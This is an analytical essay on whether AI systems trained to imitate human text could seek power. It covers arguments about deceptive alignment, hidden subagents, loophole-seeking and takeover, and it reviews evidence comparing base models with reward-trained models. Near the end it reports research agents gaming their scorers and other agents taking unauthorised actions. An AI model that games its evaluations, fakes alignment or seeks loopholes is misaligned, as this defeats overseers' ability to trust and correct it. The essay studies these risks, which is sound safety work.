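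Cohen and Hutter adapt this argument to imitators as the "Attention Director Argument". According to this argument, very good prediction sometimes requires choices about what to think, and those choices serve the goal of predicting accurately. Most goals are easiest to reach with complete control over humanity. The conclusion is that the part of the network that makes the choices will notice this and try to get that control.

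Yudkowsky's essay is broader and vaguer than the reconstruction. He warns that any powerful optimization that doesn't share human values is frightening, even if it only "wants to answer questions", and he imagines an oracle that fills the universe with tiny users asking easy questions. But his oracle also improves its own source code, which a base model doesn't do. So the rebuttal below applies to a version of the argument adapted to imitators, and a self-improving oracle could still be as dangerous as he feared.

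Their first reply is that taking over the world helps mainly with long-term goals, and the prediction of a token is finished almost at once. The main reply concerns what the subroutine would have to know. To pursue a goal, it needs some model of what its choices lead to. Cohen and Hutter compare two:

- Model N covers only the computation. Its input is a choice of what to think about, and its output is an estimate of how accurate the prediction will be.
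- Model M also includes the planet, the computer on it that runs the network, and the ways in which the subroutine's choices could affect everything else.

In the chemist's notebook example, a subroutine might choose between recalling similar reactions and checking the arithmetic. Model N would contain lessons such as "recall works better when the reagent is common", and Model M would contain the same lessons but also represent a data centre.

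The rebuttal starts from the premise that the subroutine's choices have no visible effect outside a computation until it ends, because engineers build computers to carry out their instructions without disturbing anything else. What happens afterwards can't affect the accuracy of a prediction the network has already made. Model N therefore accounts for everything the subroutine has ever influenced. Model M is more complex and predicts no better, so a learner that favors simpler explanations will end up with Model N. The rebuttal's conclusion is that a subroutine with Model N has no reason to seek power over people, because nothing in its model connects its choices to them.

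One objection is that a network that predicts human writing already has to know a great deal about Earth, including its computers, so Model M might require little more. Cohen and Hutter answer that knowledge of the world doesn't include how one's own options connect to it. A city map can show every street without showing where its reader is standing. To choose between actions, the subroutine would also have to work out the consequences of actions it doesn't take, and a description of what happens on Earth doesn't include those consequences. Something has to specify which machine, and which part of its memory, would change with each choice.

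A modern network trained on thousands of pages about language models and data centres may need to add very little to make that connection. But the connection brings no benefit during training, so even a small addition counts against it. In this respect, the rebuttal is stronger than it first appears.

Physical side effects don't save the argument either. *Dreams of Friendliness* points out that every computation moves something, such as the parts of a hard drive, and a commenter there recalls that programmers once made large drives creep across the floor and raced them. But a subroutine inside a predictor would get no information about such effects. Under *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, another commenter adds that gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, can't teach a network to hack its own hardware. The algorithm calculates how each weight affects the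 loss assuming the computer works normally, so the calculation leaves out the effects of successful hacking. The commenter thought that evolutionary algorithms or self-modifying systems would be more likely to discover such hacks by chance.

### A plan that nobody carries out

Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter in 2023 that if you can simulate a human doing mathematics or means-end reasoning (working out which actions would achieve a goal), the ability to do both must be somewhere inside you. Cohen and Hutter add a second step to get their "Rational Subroutine Argument", in which the subroutine that does this reasoning will discover that controlling people is the best way to achieve its ends, and so will take control. The post they cite contains only the first step, and they object mainly to the second.

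They distinguish two kinds of planning. Human planning is fairly good but a bit lazy, whereas the kind that ends in world conquest considers every available resource. An imitator needs the first kind to predict people, but it isn't obvious why the second would help.

Their other objection applies however good the planning is. A planning subroutine takes a goal, a list of possible actions and a model of what the actions do, and returns a plan. Suppose the goal is to manufacture computers and the possible actions are keystrokes that send emails and move money. The subroutine returns a list of keystrokes, but no computers get made because nobody has pressed the keys. The list is a set of values in memory that the rest of the network uses to predict what a person with that goal would write.

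Returning the plan would carry it out only if the possible actions were themselves changes to that computer's memory. But none of the people the network imitates plan by writing values into the memory of the machine that is predicting them, so imitation gives no reason to run the planner with those inputs.

The distinction is sound, and it also shows what could go wrong, because a short program can supply the missing part by pressing the keys.

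### Optimal behaviour, hidden goals and imagined broadcasters

The remaining arguments in Cohen and Hutter's paper are that training might settle on the wrong explanation of human behaviour. David Krueger suggested in 2019 that "achieve X" is simpler to represent than "achieve X as a human would". An imitator trained on people doing X well might therefore learn the simpler idea and pursue X by any means. Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to fit all its data, which clearly shows that people don't act optimally. For example, someone might agonise for hours over the wording of a paper without first seizing the world's resources to make sure of the result.

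Deceptive alignment is a more elaborate possibility. Hubinger and colleagues described it in their 2019 paper on learned optimization, mainly with examples from reinforcement learning. In an imitator, the network would contain a subagent, meaning a goal-directed part with a lasting aim. The subagent would predict that poor imitation would cause training to change its weights, so it would imitate well until training ended and then pursue its own aim.

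Cohen and Hutter doubt that a subagent would acquire such beliefs, for the reasons behind Model N. They also doubt that it would survive training. To imitate well, the network must contain another part that works out what a human would do, and during training the subagent only ever approves that part's answer. This takes no intelligence, so training should gradually remove the subagent or put its weights to better use. They admit this isn't a "knockdown argument", partly because the two parts might share weights.

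The rock comparison also assumes that the subagent does nothing useful. A subagent that chose well what to think about would improve the predictions, so training would keep it. It would still have no evidence for a model of the outside world, so the argument from Model N is the more important of the two.

In the strangest of the six, from Christiano, a very powerful predictor might give significant weight to the hypothesis that its data come from intelligent beings elsewhere, who broadcast imitations of human text so that they can later insert a harmful "mistake". Christiano considered this possible but not likely. Cohen and Hutter answer that the distribution the beings are supposed to sample from would explain the same data more simply on its own, so the predictor could use it without assuming the beings exist.

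### Why instrumental habits might outrun restraint

Soares's argument depends only on the network's habits, not on a hidden subagent or even a planner with a goal of its own. The first half is that a network can't predict a good researcher in new areas without habits such as removing obstacles and gaining options. The second half, as Karnofsky summarises it in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, is that the network will learn these habits well before it learns to reliably avoid plainly unacceptable acts, such as making and releasing a bioweapon.

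This sets a low bar for safety. In the situations it will actually meet, the network only has to avoid doing things Karnofsky would instantly recognise as dangerous. It doesn't need to have good values or accept correction in every conceivable situation. Soares still expects the network to fail, for several reasons.

One reason a predictor might learn people's instrumental subgoals better than their restraint is the amount of data. People pursue instrumental subgoals in nearly everything they write about, while situations that seriously test their restraint are rarer. A predictor can easily learn that a decent researcher wouldn't murder a stranger for research funds, even if nobody would find out, but it would have more trouble learning what she would do after discovering how to conquer the world, since no text records such a case.

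The data are also ambiguous because ordinary good behaviour fits many underlying aims. Someone who secretly wanted to turn the planet into paperclips wouldn't murder strangers for their money either, because that would be a bad way to get paperclips. Accurate prediction therefore doesn't require the network to learn real decency.

Errors in the two kinds of habit also have different consequences. If an attempt to remove an obstacle fails, the obstacle is still there, and the model can see this and try again. When restraint fails, nothing in the task need go wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that a useful move fails 10% of the time and the model gets three independent tries. It then fails altogether only 0.1% of the time. Suppose that restraint also lapses in 0.1% of steps, but nothing corrects it. Over 1,000 steps, the chance of at least one lapse is

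$$1-0.999^{1000}\approx 63\%$$

Real lapses wouldn't be independent, and most might be trivial. The calculation shows only how feedback could make a model steadily more competent during a long project without making it more careful.

Finally, restraint gets in the way of instrumental habits, and a model that is good at getting round obstacles may find a course of action that obeys the letter of a prohibition but defeats its purpose. Wentworth's account of how researchers recover from failed ideas suggests how this could happen. An AI working on a way to keep AI systems correctable might find that the goal is impossible as stated. If it then works out what the goal was for and looks for another way to achieve that, it will tend to look for loopholes, which are most likely to lie where its instructions differ from what people meant. Wentworth gives this argument much less weight than Soares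 does.

The claim about the amount of data is the easiest to dispute. People constantly keep promises, wait their turn and leave other people's property alone, and text is full of such behaviour, along with laws, apologies and arguments about ethics. One commenter doubted that prediction would produce such a researcher at all, but thought that if it did, the model could plausibly acquire a strong preference for following norms. Another suggested having the AI summarise its plans and asking a language model whether most people would find them obviously dangerous. This would use what the language model had learned from text about right and wrong, but it would work only if the AI summarised its plans honestly and the danger was visible in the summaries.

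A third commenter warned against treating all instrumental subgoals alike. A chemist who keeps a spare bottle of solvent, for example, is preserving her options in a harmless way. Soares would have to show that such small habits grow into dangerous ones in unfamiliar situations, and that nothing in the human text limits that growth as it is limited in people.

The commenter who played both sides of Soares's imaginary game gave an example of how hard this is to settle. The attacker proposes an AI that kills the people making AI more capable, so that networks stay simple enough to understand. The defender answers that the training text contains many arguments against this. The attacker says that the researcher the AI imitates accepts killing in some wars, and that a consistent thinker might extend the principle. The defender says that any model predicting a murderous manifesto from her would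 incur a large loss. The attacker then suggests that the AI might find some arrangement that kills the people advancing AI without making her feel responsible. The defender imagines a biology company so bureaucratic that its well-meaning staff together produce a bioweapon. The defender concedes that the training text may not specifically rule this out, but calls it a wild departure from studying neurons. The commenter couldn't decide whether this made the danger far-fetched or showed how far an AI could move beyond its data through long reflection.

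### When software acts on the text

Cohen and Hutter's replies are strongest for a single forward pass. Even with the same weights, several of their assumptions change if a program sends each email the model writes, runs each piece of code, and adds the results to the context before the model continues.

| Assumption behind the replies | One prediction | A long task with software acting on the text |
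|---|---|---|
| Choices have no visible effect on the world | True | False, because the results come back as text |
| Nobody carries out the plan | True | False |
| The goal is over almost at once | True | False for the simulated author, whose project may last months |
| The model imitates people well | Likely on familiar text | Uncertain in new territory |

A subroutine deep in the network may go on using Model N, because each forward pass still starts and ends as before. The simulated author doesn't have that limitation. If the chemist writes to a supplier and the supplier answers, the text links her action to its effect. The predictor was trained on many accounts of people sending emails to get things, so it can already write her next message sensibly, without any part of the network having to learn that it runs on a computer.

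Whose goal it is matters less in this setting. An email that a program sends because a character wanted it sent has the same effect as one sent to serve a scheming subroutine's goal. The distinction between predictor and author still helps in one way, because a user can end the story. A base model continuing the chemist's notebook has no goal of continuing it tomorrow, unless the chemist, as the model portrays her, would act to keep it going.

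So the replies about Model N and unexecuted plans don't answer Soares's version. That leaves Cohen and Hutter's main argument, that a good imitator would behave like a person, and people don't take over the world. Soares agrees that a perfect copy of a decent researcher would be safe, but they disagree about how an imperfect copy would fail. Cohen and Hutter expect an advanced imitator to stay close to human behaviour, while Soares expects it to lose its restraint before it loses its skill.

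A commenter on Karnofsky's write-up compared Soares's worry to fearing that an advanced chess engine would play bad moves because it found them beautiful. The commenter argued that training determines what the engine does, and that training on human values would likewise determine what an AI does. The comparison fits a system whose score covers every situation better than it fits an imitator. Winning defines a good move in every chess position, even one nobody has seen, but a record of what scientists wrote doesn't define the right action for a scientist in a new situation.

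Some scientific searches, such as a search through candidate proteins for a drug, are as narrow as a chess program's, so the difficulty of a task doesn't by itself show that it needs an agent. The comparison with chess no longer holds when the AI has to decide which problem to work on, or how to get the money and samples.

Chess also gives a little evidence against Soares. The chess imitator described earlier played much worse from shuffled starting positions, but almost all its moves were still legal, so the constraint generalized better than the skill. However, the rules of chess are short and applied to every move in the training data, whereas nobody can write down a short rule for what counts as plainly unacceptable.

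### Learning from people and learning from rewards

Byrnes is far more pessimistic about AI than Cohen and Hutter, but he agrees with them that imitators aren't dangerous in this way by default. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), he argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI) will lie and cheat whenever that helps it, and won't care who dies, unless somebody invents a way to prevent it. He begins by asking how an AI that can do something very improbable, such as found a new science, finds the right actions among so many useless ones.

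He sees only two workable answers. One is consequentialism, where the AI has preferences about the future and searches for actions that satisfy them. Reinforcement learning and planning algorithms work this way, and he says that people who used them before language models became popular know how they exploit any gap in their instructions. If such a system's goal is a happy user, drugging the user becomes an option. If it is penalised for lying, it learns not to get caught. The other answer is imitation. An AI that does what a skilled person would do gets its good actions from people, along with the ordinary human reluctance to drug or deceive someone.

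A commenter objected that developers now use more and more reinforcement learning, so current models may no longer owe their abilities to imitation. Byrnes maintains that they mostly do, and cites several papers to argue that reinforcement learning adds less than it may seem to. He says some observations would trouble him, such as a model trained from random weights by rewards alone that turned out not to be ruthless, or a well-behaved model whose written reasoning had drifted so far from human writing that it was no longer in any language. These tests are useful because they separate the effects of imitation and reinforcement learning, which are mixed together in a finished commercial model.

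Byrnes thinks the safety of imitation won't last, because imitation can't take AI to superintelligence. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humanity invented its sciences without outside help, and he asks whether the models could do the same. They would have to store new ideas in their weights, and they would need a way to choose which to keep. He argues that if they kept whatever seemed right, their errors would build up until the whole system went wrong. If they kept what worked, the test of what worked would act as an objective, and learning from it would gradually outweigh what they had learned from people.

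If the models began with 10 trillion tokens of human text and added 10 trillion tokens of their own selected work every century, human text would make up only a tenth of the total after nine centuries. One commenter answered that developers could keep training the models' character throughout, so that the share of character training never fell towards zero. The commenter also pointed out that people interpret new experiences through the values they already have, which often strengthens those values. Another commenter asked why a model couldn't imitate the whole human process of invention, since human inventors pursue goals without being ruthless. Byrnes answered, as in his argument about fixed weights, that an imitator can't copy how people learn.

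Continued character training would deal with the arithmetic. It would be less certain to deal with Soares's problem, because the examples of good character would still come from situations people had already thought of, while the models in the box would encounter new ones.

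## What do today's research systems show about imitation alone?

Today's research systems don't show how far imitation alone can go, because none of the leading ones relies only on imitation. When GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, solves an open problem in mathematics, it draws on what it learned from predicting text and on later outcome-based training. It also works inside a program that lets it try ideas for hours and checks the result. Any of these could account for most of its success.

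A clean comparison would give a base model and its outcome-trained version the same tools, time and unsolved problems. The main published comparisons use much smaller models and problems with known answers. They help separate the contribution of imitation from that of outcome training, but they are weak evidence about new research.

### How repeated sampling turns a predictor into a search

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

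$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model writes a correct proof once in 1,000 attempts ($p=0.1\%$). In $k=5{,}000$ attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof is about 99.3%. Somebody with a program that recognises correct proofs would therefore almost always get one, even though a reader who saw a single attempt would probably think the model useless for this problem.

Sampling and checking together form a search outside the predictor, so the whole system searches even if the predictor doesn't. The predictor runs the same forward passes whether the program keeps its proof or deletes it. The checker determines what the search selects for and how dangerous the search is. A proof checker keeps the search narrow. If the program instead kept whichever emails brought in the most money, it would be searching for ways to influence people, even with the same predictor.

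The checker has to be very reliable when successes are rare. If it wrongly accepts a fraction $f$ of the failed attempts, the share of accepted attempts that are really correct is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

With $p=0.1\%$ and a checker that catches 99% of wrong proofs, only about 9% of the proofs that pass are right. This helps explain why external search has worked best in mathematics and programming, where software can check an answer with almost no errors.

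Sampling can't make up for a lack of ability, either. If the model's chance of success on each try, $p$, is one in a billion, 5,000 tries give it only a 0.0005% chance of succeeding at least once. A program that typed random characters would eventually find a proof, but not in any realistic time. Imitation makes the search practical by raising $p$ enough for a feasible number of tries to succeed.

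### Does outcome-based training add ability?

Researchers compare models before and after outcome-based training using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ tries. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used it in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* to test models trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The trained models did better than the base models they started from when each had one try per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them on every mathematics benchmark when given tens or hundreds of tries. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 tries.

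An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen.

| | Success per try, problem A | Success per try, problem B | Average, 1 try | Average, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 2% | 3.5% | 99.7% |
| After outcome-based training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training has made the model far more reliable on A, but it no longer makes the unusual attempts that sometimes solved B. Yue and colleagues saw a similar trade-off during training. In one run, single-try accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries, fell.

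A model that makes hundreds of attempts might sometimes guess a right answer after faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the right answers to the hardest problems the models could solve. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model produced at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME, a difficult American competition, it did so for five of the six they could judge clearly. The pattern was the same in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

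They concluded that the trained models' reasoning ability "remains bounded" by that of their base models. They contrasted this with distillation, in which a model learns to reproduce the written reasoning of a stronger one. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved clearly more problems than its base model, however many tries the two were given. Distillation is a form of imitation learning, so in this comparison imitation extended what a model could do and training with rewards didn't. But DeepSeek-R1 had gone through outcome-based training, so the result doesn't show that human text alone would have been enough.

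### Getting more from a base model without rewards

If outcome-based training mostly makes a model's existing solutions more likely, a better way of sampling from the base model might have the same effect. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested a method called power sampling. It draws a whole answer $x$ with a probability proportional to

$$p(x)^{\alpha}$$

where $p(x)$ is the base model's probability for the entire answer and $\alpha$ is 4. Low temperature raises probabilities to a power too, but it does this one token at a time.

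The difference matters when a probable opening leads to several answers that are each less probable. Suppose that one opening word leads to a single answer, which has a probability of 40%, and another leads to two answers, which have a probability of 30% each. At a temperature of 1/4, the model chooses the second opening 84% of the time, because its two answers have a combined probability of 60%. Power sampling chooses the first opening 61% of the time, because the most probable complete answer starts there.

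No program can calculate $p(x)^{\alpha}$ for every possible answer. Karan and Du's program instead writes a draft, picks a random point in it and has the model rewrite everything after that point. It then keeps or rejects the new version according to the model's own probabilities, and repeats the process many times. These are their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model with 7 billion weights.

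| | Competition mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Science questions (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Base model, power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

In mathematics, low temperature alone recovered two thirds of the gain from reinforcement learning, and power sampling recovered 87%. Power sampling also beat the reinforcement-trained model at programming, perhaps because that model's reinforcement learning had covered only mathematics. Power sampling is an external search, and it generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. But it selects text only by its probability under the model, without any information about which answers are right. The results are therefore good evidence that most of this improvement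 was already available in the base model.

Power sampling did much worse on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested it on 120 AIME problems with a newer base model, Qwen3-4B-Base. Reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%, but power sampling gave no consistent improvement over always choosing the most probable token. Power sampling also had trouble with long answers. In one comparison, the share of responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and more responses ended in repetition.

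They then generated solutions with the base model, but substituted the trained model's most likely next token wherever it was different. This changed only about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. With 256 tries, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, versus 61.4% for the trained model alone, so it kept much of the base model's variety.

The base model could evidently carry out most of the reasoning but often failed to choose the right direction, like the imitator in the earlier Alice example who handles 990 routine steps and fails at the ten that matter. But 4% is still a lot of guidance, since the combined responses averaged about 6,200 tokens and the trained model therefore intervened roughly 250 times per response.

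Making the base model start with the word "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35% of the gain. Like the prompts discussed earlier, an opening word can select a better kind of document. Zhang, Lu and colleagues cite work that traces this cue to the base model's training data. If those data included reasoning written by other AI systems, Qwen3-4B-Base isn't purely an imitator of people, and we can't attribute its successes or failures to human text alone.

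### Problems that the base model never solves

Reinforcement learning needs some successes to strengthen. The usual algorithm in these studies compares several attempts at the same problem, so if they all fail, it has no better attempt to reinforce. At a success rate of 0.1%, only about 0.8% of groups of eight attempts contain a success. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a proof that no algorithm in this family can make progress if the base model never produces a correct answer. In line with this, *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that a base model's pass@k generally predicts how well it will do after reinforcement learning.

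Knowing how to do each step of a task may not be enough to complete it. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) found models that reliably performed every step but didn't learn to combine them, because they never produced a complete solution during training. After a modest amount of direct instruction in combining steps, the models occasionally succeeded, and reinforcement learning then led to large gains.

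But developers can sometimes get around this limit by training in stages. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used a family of invented problems designed to require unfamiliar strategies. The starting model solved none of them in 128 tries each, but solved them all after staged reinforcement learning. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each try would fail 128 times in a row 88% of the time, so bad luck could explain failure on one problem but is unlikely to explain failure on the whole family. The starting model had already been instruction-trained, though, so it wasn't a base model.

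The results on ordinary mathematics are mixed. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that during standard training, a model learned to solve some problems it had failed in all 256 tries, but losses on other problems increasingly offset these gains. When the researchers restricted training to the hardest group of problems, pass@256 rose above the base model's. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) found that trained models lost more solvable problems than they gained across its benchmarks. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256, but the models received guidance from a teacher on problems near or beyond their limits, so some of the new ability may have come from the teacher.

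These findings are compatible. If a model already solves a problem occasionally, reinforcement learning mostly makes it solve that problem more reliably. Reinforcement learning seems more likely to add something new when training concentrates on problems the model can only just solve. Qu similarly argues that the answer to the dispute depends on the base model.

Reinforcement learning can reach further than repeated sampling because it stores what it finds. Suppose a proof needs two unusual steps, and the model takes each with a probability of 0.1%. Sampling whole proofs would take about a million tries on average. If the model can first learn one step on an easier problem, which takes about 1,000 tries, it will then need only about 1,000 more for the other. A base model with fixed weights starts each attempt with the same small chance, unless a program puts earlier successes into its context.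 A checker that could approve each step separately would give external search the same advantage.

Yue and colleagues' conclusion is difficult to extend to the largest systems because they studied fairly short training runs on small models. They left open whether much more training could eventually surpass the base model.

### What the results in mathematics show

The most impressive research by AI so far is in mathematics. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August 2026, presents ten results on long-standing open problems. In May, the company had announced a disproof of a conjecture by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. Noga Alon, who has solved dozens of Erdős's problems, told Quanta Magazine that such AI models are "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done".

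The August results came with proofs in Lean, a formal language in which software can check every step. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), mathematicians still had to confirm that each formal statement matched the original problem, and none of the ten results had been peer-reviewed. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that OpenAI also tried an undisclosed number of other major problems without success. Without that number, nobody can estimate $p$, and a few successes could come from either a very able model or a huge number of attempts.

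*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) avoided this problem by choosing its questions in advance. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, selected 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. He judged that a solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Five AI models each had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. They could run code, consult older papers and delegate work to copies of themselves. An attempt succeeded only if Lean accepted a proof or disproof. A pre-release version of Astra solved two conjectures, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

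Astra solved three more in further attempts, often with larger budgets. One was a question Erdős asked in 1931. In the set 1, 2, 4, 8, every selection of numbers has a different total. Continuing to double gives a set of $n$ numbers with the same property, whose largest member is half of $2^n$. Erdős asked whether the largest member of any such set must be at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$. The best known construction had reduced the fraction to about 22%, and Astra proved that it can be made as small as one likes.

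The repeated attempts show how much $p$ can vary between problems. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four. It solved the 1931 problem in two of four attempts, and two others in one of three attempts each. On 56 of the remaining problems, it made 172 complete attempts and never succeeded. If its average chance of success on these had been 5% per attempt, we would have expected about nine successes.

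Repeating whole attempts can therefore help on problems that the model solves a third of the time, but it would be very expensive on most of the others. The first two solutions came from a run that cost about $20,000, and all the attempts cost over $220,000 in total. Much of the search happens within each attempt, as the model tries ideas, runs code and revises its proof, so a high success rate per attempt is not evidence that the network needs little search.

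Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a web page that tracks the benchmark, listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from 722 manuscripts of proofs that OpenAI released that month. An unreleased model wrote the manuscripts, and many came with Lean proofs. According to The Next Web, OpenAI said the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Unlike the benchmark, the release doesn't provide a success rate on problems that someone other than OpenAI chose in advance.

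These results show that a system whose knowledge comes largely from human text can do more than repeat what people have already proved, but they don't rule out Byrnes's view that imitation can't form new concepts. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods, and that experts need time to tell a new idea from a rearrangement of old ones. Quanta Magazine describes an earlier AI solution that used an existing branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem. That discovery is valuable, but it is closer to recombining existing ideas than to inventing a new branch of mathematics.

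### Research without an automatic checker

AI agents have done much worse when no program could check whether they had succeeded. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for using the model and further credits for experiments. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers. They rejected both, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

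The agents did all the engineering without help, and their initial ideas closely resembled the original authors' ideas. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction. They spent less than half the money available for the model.

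The agents also had AI reviewers, which rejected every draft and raised many of the objections the human authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats to their existing results instead of redesigning the research. So recognising a bad paper wasn't enough to produce a good one. In the earlier formula, rejecting failures helps only if some of the new attempts are better.

This looks a lot like what Soares expects from a poor imitation of Alice, which keeps doing research-like things after it has stopped making progress. These agents weren't pure imitators, so their failure can't show that imitation in particular is at fault, but it does show that current outcome-based training doesn't reliably supply the missing skill. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and found nearly all the same failures.

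With only two papers, the study is too small to give a reliable success rate. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues chose this design partly because anonymous peer review is a poor alternative. A developer can submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that are accepted, which is repeated sampling with an unreliable checker.

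### Karnofsky's test

In *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, Karnofsky proposed that Soares should become less confident if an AI, or an easily identified group of AIs, were the main contributor to a serious piece of alignment research. The research would have to be about as impressive as the weaker entries on a list of respected work from the time, which included janus's *Simulators*. The AI would have to be trained much as models were in early 2023, by next-token prediction with some reinforcement learning from human feedback. At least some such AIs would have to still seem silly in important ways or show little sign of reflecting on their goals, and humanity would have to still exist.

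Karnofsky added that papers that merely resembled those on the list wouldn't count. The research couldn't depend on a "weird trick" and would have to show that the AI could really work through the problem and go beyond the current frontier. Soares thought a clear signal was possible but was less optimistic about getting one, because people had often placed their hopes in alignment work that he considered obviously hopeless.

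The strongest candidate so far is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In this study, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, such as deception and flattery. Five agents worked in parallel on each behaviour. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour and received a score from a separate program. It then tried to improve on the result, for up to 48 hours. A method didn't count if it clearly damaged the model's general ability.

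The best methods reduced all ten behaviours. They also worked on tests that the agents hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea for reducing one of the behaviours. Together they covered seven of the ten. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

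The comparison favours the agents because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. Chen and colleagues also point out that the agents' score was the best of about 150, and the best of many noisy measurements is usually too high. If all 150 methods had been equally good and the measurement errors followed a bell curve, the winner would still have scored about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. The tests on unseen benchmarks are better evidence that the improvement was real.

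The study meets Karnofsky's test only in part:

| Karnofsky's condition | Chen and colleagues' study |
|---|---|
| AI is the main contributor | Partly. Agents devised the methods, but people chose the problems and built the system that scored them |
| The work pushes beyond the frontier | Doubtful. Agents improved scores on behaviours that researchers could already measure |
| Training resembles that of early 2023 | No. Leading models now go through much more outcome-based training |
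| Some such AIs still seem silly or unreflective | Plausibly, since the same model showed poor research judgment in Kirgis and colleagues' study |

The change in training matters most for the question of imitation. Karnofsky wanted to know whether a system trained mostly by prediction could do this work without dangerous habits. Even a brilliant paper by Opus 4.8 would not show whether the ability came from prediction or from rewards.

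The study still supports his narrower claim that useful alignment research doesn't always require much reflection about goals. Soares could answer that this is the routine work he had already set aside, since the agents could see from the scoring program after every attempt whether they were making progress. Opus 4.8 did well with that program and badly on Kirgis and colleagues' open-ended questions, though the two tasks also differed in other ways.

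The agents sometimes tried to exploit the scoring. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 runs and excluded the 2.4% in which they detected cheating, such as resubmitting an unchanged method in case it scored higher by chance or secretly using benchmark data. Other AI agents tested in 2026 took unauthorised actions. Their behaviour isn't evidence about pure imitators, because they had gone through outcome-based training and ran in software that acted on what they wrote.

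Karnofsky also said he would move towards Soares's view if AI were often the lead author of work about as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature* but still produced no serious alignment research. The results in mathematics bring the first condition closer. However, a gap between mathematics and alignment could also come from the difficulty of checking alignment work, since mathematics has proof checkers and most alignment research doesn't.

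That difficulty affects Karnofsky's test, which relies on experts to judge whether a paper is impressive. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI systems could produce alignment research that looks convincing but contains important errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Karnofsky foresaw that he and Soares might judge the same paper differently, and wrote that each of them would then think events had supported his own view.
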